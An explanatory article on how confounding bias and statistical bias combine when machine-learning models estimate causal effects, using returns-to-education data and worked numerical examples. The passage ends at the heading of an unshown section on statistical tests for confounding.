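# Confounding bias and statistical bias in machine-learning estimates of causal effects

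## What must a predictor learn to foresee the effect of an intervention?

Confounding bias and statistical bias can both cause errors when a machine-learning model estimates the effect of an action from observational data, meaning records collected without an experiment. Confounding bias arises when the variable acted on and the result share causes, because the records then mix the effect of the action with the effects of those causes. Statistical bias arises when the model, averaged over the datasets it might have learned from, does not reproduce the pattern in the records. The problem arises wherever an experiment would be unethical or too expensive but someone must still decide whether to prescribe a drug or change a law.

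### Two questions about schooling

In the United States in 2025, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over earned $966 a week with a high-school diploma and no college, and $1,578 with a bachelor's degree and nothing higher, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*. A lender can use these figures to guess an applicant's income from her education. But a school-leaver deciding whether to enrol needs to compare what she would earn with the degree to what she would earn without it. The $612 difference between the medians may be a poor estimate of how much the degree would raise her pay, because people who take degrees differ in other ways from people who don't. *Causal Returns to Education* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2025) names ability, family background, motivation and access to credit as factors that surveys often miss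 and that tend to go with both schooling and pay.

The true effect of schooling may not be smaller than the raw comparison suggests. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos collected 182 pairs of estimates from 140 studies. Ordinary regression gave an average return of 7.0% in earnings per extra year of schooling. Estimates that used an instrumental variable (an outside influence on schooling, such as a change in the school-leaving age, that affects pay only through schooling) averaged 9.7%. Errors in recorded schooling may lower the regression figure, and a school-leaving law affects people who may gain more than average from another year.

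Other economists put the causal return lower. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The returns to education*, surveyed 79 estimates, most of them based on school-leaving laws, with an average of 8.2%. They argued that the true figure is 0–3% after allowing for unpublished studies with null or negative results. Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, ran the standard corrections for publication bias on the same data and got 5–6%. In *School Pays, Even If There Is Publication Bias*, published by the Center for Global Development, he also reports that Clark and Nielsen's curve-fitting procedure gave an average of 2.75% on simulated data with a true return of 6%, which is a good reason to distrust the bottom of their range. The dispute is about what graduates would have earned with less schooling, which no survey can record, rather than what they actually earn.

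### Where the data come from

A pair of equations makes the two questions precise. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, use, they are

X = τ(C, noise)

Y = f(X) + ξ

The treatment X is the variable that someone might set, here schooling, and the outcome Y is the wage. The function τ describes what determines a person's schooling, and the causal function f describes how schooling affects the wage. The term ξ contains everything else that affects the wage, and it averages zero over the whole population. C is something like ability, which influences schooling through τ and the wage as part of ξ. A common cause of treatment and outcome is called a confounder, and one that is missing from the data is called a hidden confounder.

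Statisticians call such equations structural because each describes a mechanism by which the variables on the right determine the one on the left. Changing a worker's schooling affects the wage through f, but changing the wage does not affect past schooling.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the first equation with X = x and leaves the second alone. Schooling then no longer depends on ability, although ability still affects the wage. Since ξ averages zero over the population, the mean outcome under do(X = x) is simply f(x). Merely looking at the people who happen to have schooling x gives the regression function instead:

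E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x]

The extra term is the average of all the other influences among people with a given x. If it is zero at every x, the regression function and the causal function are the same. They differ if more able people stay at school longer, because the term is then not zero at every x.

An invented population of 1,000 workers shows how large this term can be. Half have high ability and half have low ability. A degree adds $10 to anyone's hourly wage, and so does high ability.

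| | With a degree | Without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 400 workers at $40 | 100 workers at $30 |
| Low ability | 100 workers at $30 | 400 workers at $20 |

Graduates earn $38 on average and everyone else earns $22, a difference of $16. If all 1,000 workers had degrees, the average would be $35, and if none had, it would be $25. So f(1) − f(0) is $10, and the remaining $6 comes from ξ. Ability puts a worker $5 above or below the population average. Four in five graduates have high ability, compared with one in five other workers, so ξ averages +$3 among graduates and −$3 among the rest.

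Confounding can also reverse the sign of a relationship. As Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) point out in *Causal Foundation Models*, if doctors reserve an intensive treatment for high-risk patients, the treated patients can do worse than the untreated even if the treatment helps. In clinical risk models, according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), the coefficient for blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to the drugs' causal effect. The coefficient can still be correct for prediction, since a patient who takes the drugs may well be at higher risk than one who doesn't, but a doctor who took it for the drugs' causal effect would stop prescribing them.

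Two variables can have the same correlation with an outcome even if changing only one of them would affect it. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) plot toy measurements of two genes that have the same strong positive correlation with a trait. One gene directly causes the trait, while the other only shares a common cause with it. Knocking out the causal gene lowers the trait, but knocking out the other leaves it unchanged.

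A further difficulty is deciding what do(X = x) stands for outside the equations. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a causal model makes testable predictions only after someone has specified which real actions count as which interventions. "Give people four more years of schooling" could mean a scholarship or a compulsory attendance law, and the two might not have the same effect on pay. Stith and colleagues list the usual safeguards as assumptions that the treatment comes in a single version and that one person's treatment does not alter another person's outcome. A government that sent every school-leaver to university could violate the second assumption, because a large new supply of graduates could change how much graduates earn.

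### What a learning method minimises

Supervised learning starts from n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a hypothesis class, the set of functions that the method is able to return. The class might contain all straight lines, or all the functions that a neural network of a given design can compute. The method looks for the member h with the smallest average loss on the examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

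This average stands in for something nobody can calculate, the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples came. With squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − h(X))²]

The choice of h does not affect the part that measures how far outcomes scatter around their conditional mean. The other part falls to zero only when h equals the regression function. A learner with unlimited data and a rich enough hypothesis class therefore arrives at $38 and $22 in the invented population, and would predict less accurately if it arrived at $35 and $25. More generally, Akbar and colleagues note that minimising the loss typically gives a biased estimate of f whenever ξ is correlated with X.

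With limited data, choosing the size of the hypothesis class involves a trade-off. A very large class contains some function that fits almost any set of examples, including their noise, so a small training loss is weak evidence that the function will predict new examples well. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of learning people's telephone numbers from their names. Only a model with enormous capacity could fit the training data, and it would be no use for predicting the number that goes with a new name. For classifiers, they quote a guarantee that, with high probability, the expected error exceeds the training error by no more than a term that grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

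Regularisation is the usual way to limit how closely a model fits its training data. The lasso, a form of linear regression, adds a penalty λ Σⱼ|βⱼ| to the squared error, which pulls the coefficients βⱼ towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero if λ is large enough. Stopping a neural network's training early has a similar purpose. The fitted model then varies less from one sample to another, but it is systematically pulled away from the pattern in the data. Helal, Hiraki and Patrinos (2026), in *Returns to Education in the United States*, describe that pull as regularisation bias, which is one form of statistical bias.

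Practitioners choose λ and compare models by measuring the loss on held-out data. This is a good check against fitting noise, but it can't detect confounding, because the held-out cases were generated in the same way as the training cases, with the same τ linking ability to schooling. A low test error means that h is close to the regression function wherever the data are plentiful.

Scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* shows that a model can predict held-out data accurately and still misestimate a causal effect. It simulates 10,000 workers whose hourly wage depends on experience, a parent's wage, ability and a degree, with a true degree effect of 2.0. Ability also makes a degree more likely. A linear regression on all four variables explains 97.5% of the variance in held-out wages and recovers the true coefficients. A regression that omits ability still explains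 96.8%, but it estimates the degree effect at about 3.0, half as large again as the true one. Graduates in the simulation score about 0.19 higher on ability than non-graduates, and each point of ability adds 5.0 to the hourly wage, so the degree coefficient absorbs nearly 1.0 of ability's effect.

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (2025) describes causal inference as prediction for a domain other than the one observed. This description is fair, and it explains why ordinary validation fails here. The school-leaver's question is about a world in which someone intervenes to set schooling, and the analyst usually has no test cases from that world.

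### From a question to a number

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes three steps for getting from a causal question to an estimate: choosing the causal quantity, establishing that observational data could in principle determine it, and estimating it from a finite sample.

The most common quantity is the average effect, E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)] for a treatment that people either get or don't. The effect for a subgroup is the same difference among people who share some characteristic z. If a degree were worth $14 an hour to the high-ability workers in the invented population and $6 to the others, the average effect would still be $10, but no worker would gain exactly that amount. The equation Y = f(X) + ξ gives everyone the same effect, so subgroup effects require a causal function f(x, z) that includes the characteristic. An estimate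 based on a school-leaving law concerns the people whom the law kept in school, which may partly explain why such estimates differ from those of ordinary regressions.

Identification is the question of whether the full distribution of the observed variables, together with stated assumptions, determines the chosen quantity. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes identification as what one could learn from infinite samples, and uses "estimation" for the error that remains with n samples. Stith and colleagues define an effect as identifiable if any two data-generating processes that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observational distribution also have the same effect. Identification can fail however large the dataset is, often because of hidden confounding.

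If the data include the confounders, identification often goes through the adjustment formula. Write Z for the measured variables, and then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] p(z)

The adjustment formula takes the mean outcome at treatment x within each group z and averages these means, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. For the invented workers with a degree, this gives 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $30 = $35, which is correct. The plain average among graduates weights the same two wages by the graduates' own shares, which gives 0.8 × $40 + 0.2 × $30 = $38.

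The formula holds under two conditions, apart from the assumptions about what counts as an intervention. The first is ignorability, also called unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same z, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Stith and colleagues call this condition untestable in practice, which is the main weakness of the method. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the population must have some chance of each treatment. If all 500 high-ability workers had degrees, the data would contain no $30 wage for a high-ability worker without one, and the formula would be missing a value it needs. A flexible model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating.

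Meeting one of these conditions can make the other harder to meet. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that Z covers all the common causes, but it can also make the treatment easier to predict from Z, sometimes so much that overlap fails. *Causal Estimation for Text Data* addresses an acute case, where the adjustment variable is a text. It proposes learning a summary of the text that keeps what matters for confounding and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap.

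Instrumental variables offer an alternative to adjustment, under further assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus provides complete rules for determining from a causal diagram whether an effect is identifiable.

Estimation is the last step, and the one where machine learning has most to offer. Helal and colleagues estimated the return to schooling for 8,145 American workers in the 2024 Current Population Survey. They used ordinary regression and five learners, including random forests and neural networks. They applied the learners within a procedure that removes the influence of the measured variables from both schooling and wages, then relates what is left. The learners put the return at 8.5–8.7% per year of schooling, and the two simplest regressions put it at about 9%. This agreement is decent evidence that the choice of functional form matters little in these data.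 It is not evidence about confounding by ability, because none of the models included ability, and a confounder missing from all of them could have shifted every estimate by a similar amount. Helal and colleagues acknowledge that flexible learners relax the assumptions about functional form but not the causal assumptions.

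## How are the two biases defined, and how do they combine?

Akbar and colleagues define confounding bias as the gap between the causal function and the regression function, and statistical bias as the gap between the regression function and the average learned predictor. Suppose that a method returns the predictor ĥ when it learns from one particular dataset, and let h̄(x) be its average prediction at x over all the datasets of that size that it might have learned from. Then

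confounding bias at x = f(x) − E[Y | X = x]

statistical bias at x = E[Y | X = x] − h̄(x)

Adding the two cancels the regression function and leaves f(x) − h̄(x), the predictor's average error as an estimate of the causal function.

Each bias is the truth minus the prediction, so a negative value means the prediction is too high. In the invented population of workers, the confounding bias is $35 − $38 = −$3 with a degree and $25 − $22 = +$3 without one. The bias in the effect of a degree is the first minus the second, −$3 − $3 = −$6. Many authors subtract in the other direction. *Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) defines the bias as the observed contrast minus the true effect, which would make the same error +$6.

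Akbar and colleagues call statistical bias a property of the estimator and confounding bias a property of the data. The formula for confounding bias contains no predictor, so replacing a straight line with a neural network cannot change it. "The data" here means the process that generates the records, and changing that process changes the bias. If a lottery decided who went to university, for example, the confounding bias would be zero. Akbar and colleagues' method alters the training examples to imitate a partial change of this kind. Their description also assumes that the analyst has already chosen which variables to condition on. If the records include ability, adjusting for it removes the confounding bias in the invented population without changing the records.

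This definition of confounding bias covers more than shared causes. In the full version of Akbar and colleagues' model, the outcome may also affect the treatment. For example, producers adjust a price in response to demand, while consumers adjust their demand in response to the price. A regression of one on the other then mixes the two relationships, even if price and demand share no cause. Akbar and colleagues count this as confounding bias too, because it also separates the regression function from the causal function f(x). *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) instead defines confounding bias as any association between treatment and outcome that randomising the treatment would eliminate. That definition can exclude selection bias, which comes from the way cases enter the dataset and can remain after randomisation. Selection bias would still create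 a gap between f(x) and the regression function in the selected data.

### From causal risk to squared bias

The causal risk of a predictor h is its expected loss in an imagined experiment that assigns treatments at random, in the same proportions as in the observed population. For schooling, this would be a lottery that kept the current number of graduates but ignored who they were. With squared loss, substituting Y = f(X) + ξ and expanding the square gives

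causal risk of h = E[ξ²] + E[(f(X) − h(X))²]

The expansion also produces the cross term 2E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))], which is zero because the lottery makes ξ independent of schooling and ξ has mean zero.

The term E[ξ²] is noise that no predictor based on X alone can remove. Even the true causal function has this much loss. The rest is the causal excess risk, and it depends on which dataset the method happened to learn from. Averaging over datasets splits it again:

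expected causal excess risk = E[(f(X) − h̄(X))²] + E[(h̄(X) − ĥ(X))²]

These are the squared bias, averaged over the treatments, and the variance, which measures how much the predictor changes from one dataset to another. The variance is the same whether the analyst wants to predict or to intervene, because it depends on the training data, which are the same for both purposes, and not on the function the analyst hopes to recover. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) make this point for linear regression in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*.

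Akbar and colleagues leave the squared bias in one piece. Since f(x) − h̄(x) is the sum of the two biases, expanding its square gives three terms. Writing B_conf for the confounding bias and B_stat for the statistical bias,

E[(f(X) − h̄(X))²] = E[B_conf(X)²] + E[B_stat(X)²] + 2E[B_conf(X) B_stat(X)]

The last of these, the cross term, is negative if the two biases tend to have opposite signs at the same x, so that they partly cancel, and positive if they tend to have the same sign. The two mean squares add up to the total only when the cross term is zero.

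### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small model makes it possible to calculate every term. Let C, N_X and N_Y be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = C + N_X

Y = X + 0.5X² + 2C + N_Y

C is a hidden confounder. Under an intervention, 2C and N_Y average zero, so the causal function is f(x) = x + 0.5x². In the observational data, C and N_X contribute equally to X, so the average value of C among cases with X = x is x/2. The term 2C therefore adds x to the average outcome, and the regression function is 2x + 0.5x². The confounding bias is the causal function minus the regression function, which is −x.

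Suppose the analyst fits a straight line to a very large sample. X has mean zero and variance 2, so 0.5x² averages 1. Because 0.5x² is also uncorrelated with x, the best-fitting line replaces that term with its average. The fit is 1 + 2x, and the statistical bias is 0.5x² − 1.

| x | Causal function | Regression function | Straight line | Confounding bias | Statistical bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
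| −2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

At x = 2 the biases partly cancel, and the line is too high by 1. At x = −2 they add up, and the line is too low by 3. Each bias has a mean square of 2 over the population. The product of the two biases, −x and 0.5x² − 1, takes opposite values at x and −x, which are equally common, so the cross term averages to zero. The total mean squared bias is therefore 2 + 2 = 4.

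A more flexible model could learn the regression function exactly, which would remove the statistical bias and halve the mean squared error from 4 to 2. But the error at x = 2 would double in size, from −1 to −2, because the line's statistical bias had offset part of the confounding bias there. The line also has a lower mean squared error across all positive x, about 1.74 compared with the flexible model's 2, though its figure for negative x is about 6.26. An analyst who only intended to raise the treatment above its average would therefore do slightly better with the line.

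Expected losses tell a similar story, once the noise is included:

| Predictor | Expected loss on observational data | Expected loss under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1 + 2x | 5 | 9 |
| Regression function, 2x + 0.5x² | 3 | 7 |
| Causal function, x + 0.5x² | 5 | 5 |

On observational data, the straight line and the true causal function have the same expected loss, so they would score about equally on a large held-out test set, and the regression function would score better than both. Under intervention, the line's loss is almost twice the causal function's.

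The noise differs between the two columns because X carries information about C when it is observed but not when someone sets it from outside. *Penalized mixed models to adjust for batch effects and unobserved confounding* (2025) divides the influence of omitted confounders into a part that the working model attributes to the measured variables, which becomes bias, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them, which becomes extra noise. Here 2C divides into X and the remainder 2C − X, which has variance 2. N_Y adds 1, so the observational noise is 3. When X is set from outside, all of 2C counts as noise, with variance 4, and N_Y again adds 1, for a total of 5. The increase from 3 to 5 equals the mean squared confounding bias, and Vankadara and colleagues prove the same relationship for their linear model.

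### When the cross term matters

The cross term is zero if either bias is zero everywhere. It is also zero in the example, because least squares with unlimited data leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every straight line. The confounding bias, −x, is a straight line, so its product with the statistical bias averages to zero. The same is true of any hypothesis class in which adding or rescaling functions gives another member of the class, provided that the confounding bias belongs to the class and no regularisation pulls the fit away from the best one.

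If the confounding is curved as well, the guarantee fails. For example, if 4(C² − 1), which also averages zero, replaces 2C in the outcome equation, the causal function is still x + 0.5x², but the regression function becomes x + 1.5x² − 2. The confounding bias is 2 − x², with a mean square of 8. The best straight line is 1 + x, and its statistical bias is 1.5x² − 3, with a mean square of 18. The two mean squares sum to 26, but the line's mean squared error as a causal estimate is 2, because the cross term is −24. A flexible model that learned the regression function would remove the statistical bias, the larger of the two, but its mean squared error would be 8, four times the line's.

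The line does well here by luck. It cannot represent a curve, so it misses both the curvature of the causal function and the curvature that the confounder adds. An analyst can use regularisation to exploit such cancellation deliberately, but only with some knowledge of the confounding, because the sign of the cross term depends on the causal function, which the analyst cannot observe.

Biases can also cancel between two treatment levels. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) points out that an unadjusted effect estimate can be correct despite confounding if the bias in the mean outcome is the same with and without treatment. Suppose that half of all workers earn $30 an hour with or without a degree, while the other half earn $40 with one and $20 without. The average effect is $10. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second take degrees, graduates average $32 and the rest average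 $22, so the raw difference is also $10. Both means are $3 too low, since they would be $35 and $25 if the whole population had degrees or had none. The data would therefore give the right estimate of a degree's effect but the wrong forecast of average pay after a university expansion.

This could not happen in the simpler population, where everyone gains the same $10. When the effect is the same for everyone and the treatment has only two levels, ξ must average zero across the treated and untreated together, so the two confounding biases have opposite signs unless both are zero. Their sizes then add up in the estimated effect, as those of the −$3 and +$3 did.

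### What counts as statistical bias

Akbar and colleagues attribute statistical bias to misspecification, meaning that the hypothesis class does not contain the function to be learned. Their formula is broader, because it compares the regression function with the average predictor the method returns, and the two can differ even if the class contains the regression function.

Regularisation can cause statistical bias even when the model class is correctly specified. Without the quadratic term, the regression function in the worked example is the straight line 2x, so a class of straight lines is correctly specified. If a penalty shrinks the slope from 2 to 1.5, the formula still gives a statistical bias of 0.5x. Here that bias cancels half of the confounding bias, because the causal function is now x. A small sample can have a similar effect. A method that predicts by averaging the outcomes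 of the nearest cases can represent almost any function, but when cases are scarce, the nearest ones may be some distance away, and averaging over them flattens peaks and fills in troughs. This bias shrinks as the sample grows and the neighbours get closer, whereas the straight line in the original example would miss the curve in a sample of any size.

The wider definition of statistical bias is more useful because confounding bias and statistical bias then add up to the whole average error. If statistical bias meant only misspecification, the decomposition would need further terms for regularisation and for small samples.

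A bigger source of confusion is that statisticians ordinarily use "bias" for any difference between an estimator's average value and the quantity it is meant to estimate. The size and even the sign of the bias then depend on the target. In the worked example, the line's prediction at x = 2 is 5, which is 1 too low as an estimate of the regression function and 1 too high as an estimate of the causal function. Under this usage, an analyst who wants the causal function would call the entire error statistical bias, including the part due to confounding.

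Published work often treats confounding as a source of bias. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) includes an entry on omitting confounders, which can push a coefficient away from zero or towards it. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023) argues that bias remains a useful concept partly because it is the clearest way to express unobserved confounding. Vankadara and colleagues define statistical bias as the squared distance from the average fit to the regression coefficients, and causal bias as the squared distance from the same fit to the causal coefficients. Their causal bias therefore corresponds to Akbar and colleagues' total bias, not to its confounding part.

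Authors also disagree about which stage of a study confounding belongs to. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) lists it among the biases of data analysis, whereas Akbar and colleagues assign it to the data. The survey's reason is that analysts can correct for confounding, unlike selection bias, after they have collected the data. But this holds only for recorded confounders, so Akbar and colleagues' description fits hidden ones better.

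The closest match to their distinction comes from targeted learning, a statistical approach that combines machine learning with explicit causal assumptions. *Targeting Learning* (2020) separates a causal gap from a statistical gap and states that the causal gap does not affect an estimator's properties. *Targeted learning* (2022) defines the causal gap as the systematic part of the error caused by departures from the identifying assumptions, and it treats misspecification as a separate problem that flexible learners can reduce. *An Application of the Causal Roadmap in Two Safety Monitoring Case Studies* (2023) calls the same gap "causal bias". These definitions cover every failed causal assumption, so they would include bias from patients who drop out of a study for reasons related to their health.

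### Other ways to divide the error

An older decomposition separates confounding from misspecification in a different order. *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding* (Genbäck and de Luna, 2017) studies treatments that people either get or don't. In its model, the outcome depends on measured characteristics plus an error ε, and treatment depends on measured characteristics plus an unobserved influence η. The correlation between ε and η, ρ, measures the hidden confounding. If hidden confounders account for 25% of the variation in η and 4% in ε, and push both in the same direction, ρ is √0.25 × √0.04 = 0.1.

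Genbäck and de Luna compared two estimators. Outcome regression fits separate linear models to the treated and the untreated, then averages the difference between their predictions. A doubly robust estimator adds a correction based on each person's estimated probability of treatment, and it avoids misspecification bias if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. They proved that the total bias of outcome regression is the sum of a confounding term and a misspecification term, and that the doubly robust estimator has only the confounding term when the treatment model is correct. That term can be substantial. For example, if everyone has a 50% chance of treatment and ρ is 0.1 for the outcomes both with and without treatment, their formula gives a bias of about 0.16 standard deviations of the outcome among people with the same measured characteristics.

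The confounding term is not quite the same for the two estimators, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confounding bias depends only on the data. The difference comes from the order of subtraction. Akbar and colleagues first measure the full distance from the causal function to the regression function, then ask how well the method fits the regression function. Genbäck and de Luna ask how well the outcome model fits the causal function, then add whatever part of the confounding the estimator picks up. In the example with curved confounding, Genbäck and de Luna's order would give a misspecification bias of 0.5x² − 1 and no confounding bias, because the best straight line through the confounder's contribution is flat at zero. Akbar and colleagues' order gives 2 − x² and 1.5x² − 3. Both pairs add up to the same error. An advantage of Akbar and colleagues' version is that the confounding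 term stays fixed when the analyst changes the model, while the other version shows more directly how much confounding biases a particular estimate.

Genbäck and de Luna note that the two confounding terms are usually close because the function that carries the confounding is often nearly linear in the measured characteristics. In their simulations, moderate hidden confounding caused more bias than misspecification did in situations they considered typical. This result depends on how curved the simulated outcomes were and how strong the confounding was, so it is weak evidence about any particular dataset.

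More recent work has divided the statistical side more finely. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, considers interrupted time series, a design for events that affect everyone at once. The analyst learns the pattern of outcomes before the event, extends it past the event and treats the gap between the extension and the actual outcomes as the effect. Cho applies this to handgun purchases after the US Supreme Court's *Heller* decision on gun rights, and splits the error of the extension into four parts:

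- identification error, the difference between the outcome's true systematic part, which includes unobserved influences, and its average given the observed variables
- approximation error, the difference between that average and the closest function that the chosen class allows
- learning error, the difference between that closest function and the one that the method learns from a limited series
- noise in the individual outcome

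The approximation error is misspecification. The learning error includes the effects of regularisation, because Cho's method favours smooth functions, and of having no data from after the event. Averaged over possible datasets, these two errors together make up what Akbar and colleagues call statistical bias. The identification error averages zero by construction among cases with the same observed variables. Confounding bias, f(x) − E[Y | X = x], does not, so the two are not direct counterparts. The identification error matters in a single series because an unobserved influence may change at about the time of the event. For example, anxiety about gun restrictions after an election could raise handgun purchases, and the analyst might attribute the rise to the court.

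An analysis can also err by estimating the wrong quantity. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, reanalysed a randomised trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer in which some men died of cardiovascular disease before they could die of the cancer. A common method treats those men as if they had left the study. At best, it estimates the therapy's effect in a world without cardiovascular deaths. A clinician may instead want to know the effect of a modified therapy that keeps only the component that acts on the cancer. They call the difference between these two effects estimand error, an estimand being the quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. They add it to non-identification error, which arises when the causal assumptions fail, and statistical error, which depends only on the observed data's distribution,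 the sample size and the statistical model.

In some hypothetical scenarios the two effects had opposite signs, but both were close to zero. In the trial of 252 men, the estimates were similar up to 24 months and diverged afterwards. Randomisation balanced the men who received oestrogen against those who received a placebo, but it did not rule out non-identification error, because an unmeasured condition that raised the risk of both kinds of death could still bias the estimated effect on cancer deaths alone.

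An analyst can also introduce estimand error by dropping cases. Hu and He (2026), in *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)*, propose a method that pairs treated people with similar untreated ones and excludes treated people who have no match. If it excludes 10% of them, and the treatment would have helped those people by 5 units more than the rest, the average effect among those who remain is 0.5 units lower than among all the treated. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) describes this as a trade-off. Estimating the effect for everyone can cause high statistical bias when overlap is poor, and narrowing the population reduces that bias but answers a slightly different question.

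Health economists divide biases differently. They often combine results from several studies in one simulation of costs and health, because no single dataset contains all the outcomes. In *Decision-analytical models as causal models*, Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026) use "model bias" for errors in the simulation's structure, such as assuming that two outcomes are independent when they are not, and "target bias" for errors in the numbers that go into it. Target bias includes confounding in a source study and differences between that study's patients and the patients the decision concerns. A simulation with a correct structure can therefore still have confounding bias from its inputs.

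The two biases are hardest to tell apart when a method learns or constructs its own summary of the confounders. Hu and He assume that the data include every confounder, but their method compares people on only two numbers calculated from all the measured characteristics. People with the same two numbers may still differ in ways that affect both treatment and outcome. Hu and He call the resulting error representation bias and describe it as residual confounding. It is a confounding bias conditional on the two numbers, but a statistical bias conditional on all the measured characteristics, because no confounding remains given those characteristics and a better summary would reduce the error.

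*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (2026) has a related problem because it uses an estimated proxy for a hidden confounder that several labels share. Its decomposition has one term for errors in the proxy and another for confounders that affect a single label and have no proxy. As the proxy becomes more accurate, the bound on the first term falls towards zero, but the bound on the second does not change.

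## Why can more data or a larger model not remove confounding bias?

A larger dataset of treatments and outcomes contains more information about the regression function, but it may contain no information about how far the regression function is from the causal function. For example, two small models can generate exactly the same data even though an intervention would have different effects in each.

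### Two models that no dataset can separate

Model A is the earlier worked example without its squared term. C, N_X and N_Y are independent standard normal variables, and the analyst sees X and Y but not C:

X = C + N_X

Y = X + 2C + N_Y

Model B has no confounder. X is normal with mean zero and variance 2, and

Y = 2X + N

where N is normal noise with variance 3, independent of X.

In both models, X and Y have a bivariate normal distribution with mean zero, so their variances and covariance determine the distribution completely. Substituting the first equation of Model A into the second gives Y = 3C + N_X + N_Y, which makes the two models easy to compare.

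| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Variance of Y | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 |
| Mean of Y under do(X = x) | x | 2x |

The joint distributions are identical, but raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 in Model A and by 2 in Model B.

An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into a number. Each dataset has the same probability under both models, so the estimates have the same distribution under both. Any estimate's distances from the two true effects, 1 and 2, add up to at least 1, so the average error must be at least 0.5 in one of the models, however many cases the analyst has. Bayesian methods have the same limitation, because an analyst who starts out thinking the two models equally likely will still think so after seeing all the data.

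Other effects fit the same data. If X = √1.6 C + √0.4 N_X and Y = √10 C + N_Y, the variances are again 2 and 11 and the covariance is 4, but X has no effect on Y. More generally, if a hidden confounder accounts for a share r of the variance of X, any effect within √(3r / (2(1 − r))) of 2 is possible. At r = 0.5 the range runs from about 0.8 to 3.2, and it widens without limit as r approaches 1. Assuming a limit on the confounder's strength would therefore narrow the range, which is the idea behind sensitivity analysis.

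### The size of the error

Linear models have a simple formula for the error. Suppose that Y = bX + aC + N, where N is independent of X and C. The slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X alone is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = b + a × Cov(X, C) / Var(X)

Econometricians call the last term omitted-variable bias. In Model A it is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the difference between the regression slope of 2 and the causal slope of 1. (Akbar and colleagues define confounding bias with the opposite sign.) The term does not depend on the number of cases. It is zero if C has no effect on the outcome or no correlation with the treatment.

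Vankadara and colleagues use a version with many treatment variables, in which the best predictive coefficients are the causal coefficients plus a vector of confounding coefficients. Regression estimates this sum. As in the small example, an ordinary regression model without a confounder can produce the same observational distribution, so the distribution does not determine how much of the sum is causal and how much is confounding.

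When an analyst fits a line to n observations from Model A, the standard error of the slope is about √(3/(2n)), which shrinks as n grows.

| Cases | Typical 95% interval for the slope | Mean squared error as an estimate of the causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.76 to 2.24 | 1.015 |
| 10,000 | 1.976 to 2.024 | 1.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9976 to 2.0024 | 1.0000015 |

The interval excludes the true effect of 1 even with 100 cases, and adding more cases narrows it around the wrong value. An experiment on 100 people that assigned X at random, keeping the variance of X the same, would have a mean squared error of about 0.025, a fortieth of the error that remains with unlimited observational data.

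A larger model doesn't help either. The regression function in Model A is the straight line 2x, so a neural network trained on enough cases would converge to that line. Even a generative model that learned the joint distribution of X and Y perfectly would learn only the three numbers that Models A and B share. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the influence of prior beliefs about statistical parameters tends to fade as the sample grows, while the influence of causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size.

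More data can also mean more variables, and these can make things worse. Suppose the analyst obtains a record of N_X and adjusts for it in Model A. Since C = X − N_X, the outcome is

Y = 3X − 2N_X + N_Y

and the coefficient of X rises from 2 to 3, further from the true value of 1. Among cases with the same N_X, all the remaining variation in X comes from the confounder. The general rule, which Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, set out, is that the omitted-variable formula applies to whatever parts of X and C the measured variables leave unexplained. N_X explains half the variance of X and none of C, so adjusting for it halves the denominator and doubles the bias. Hartwig, Tilling and Davey Smith (2024), in *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies*, warn of this effect,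 known as bias amplification, when analysts add variables without knowing their causal role.

### Can a statistical test detect confounding?

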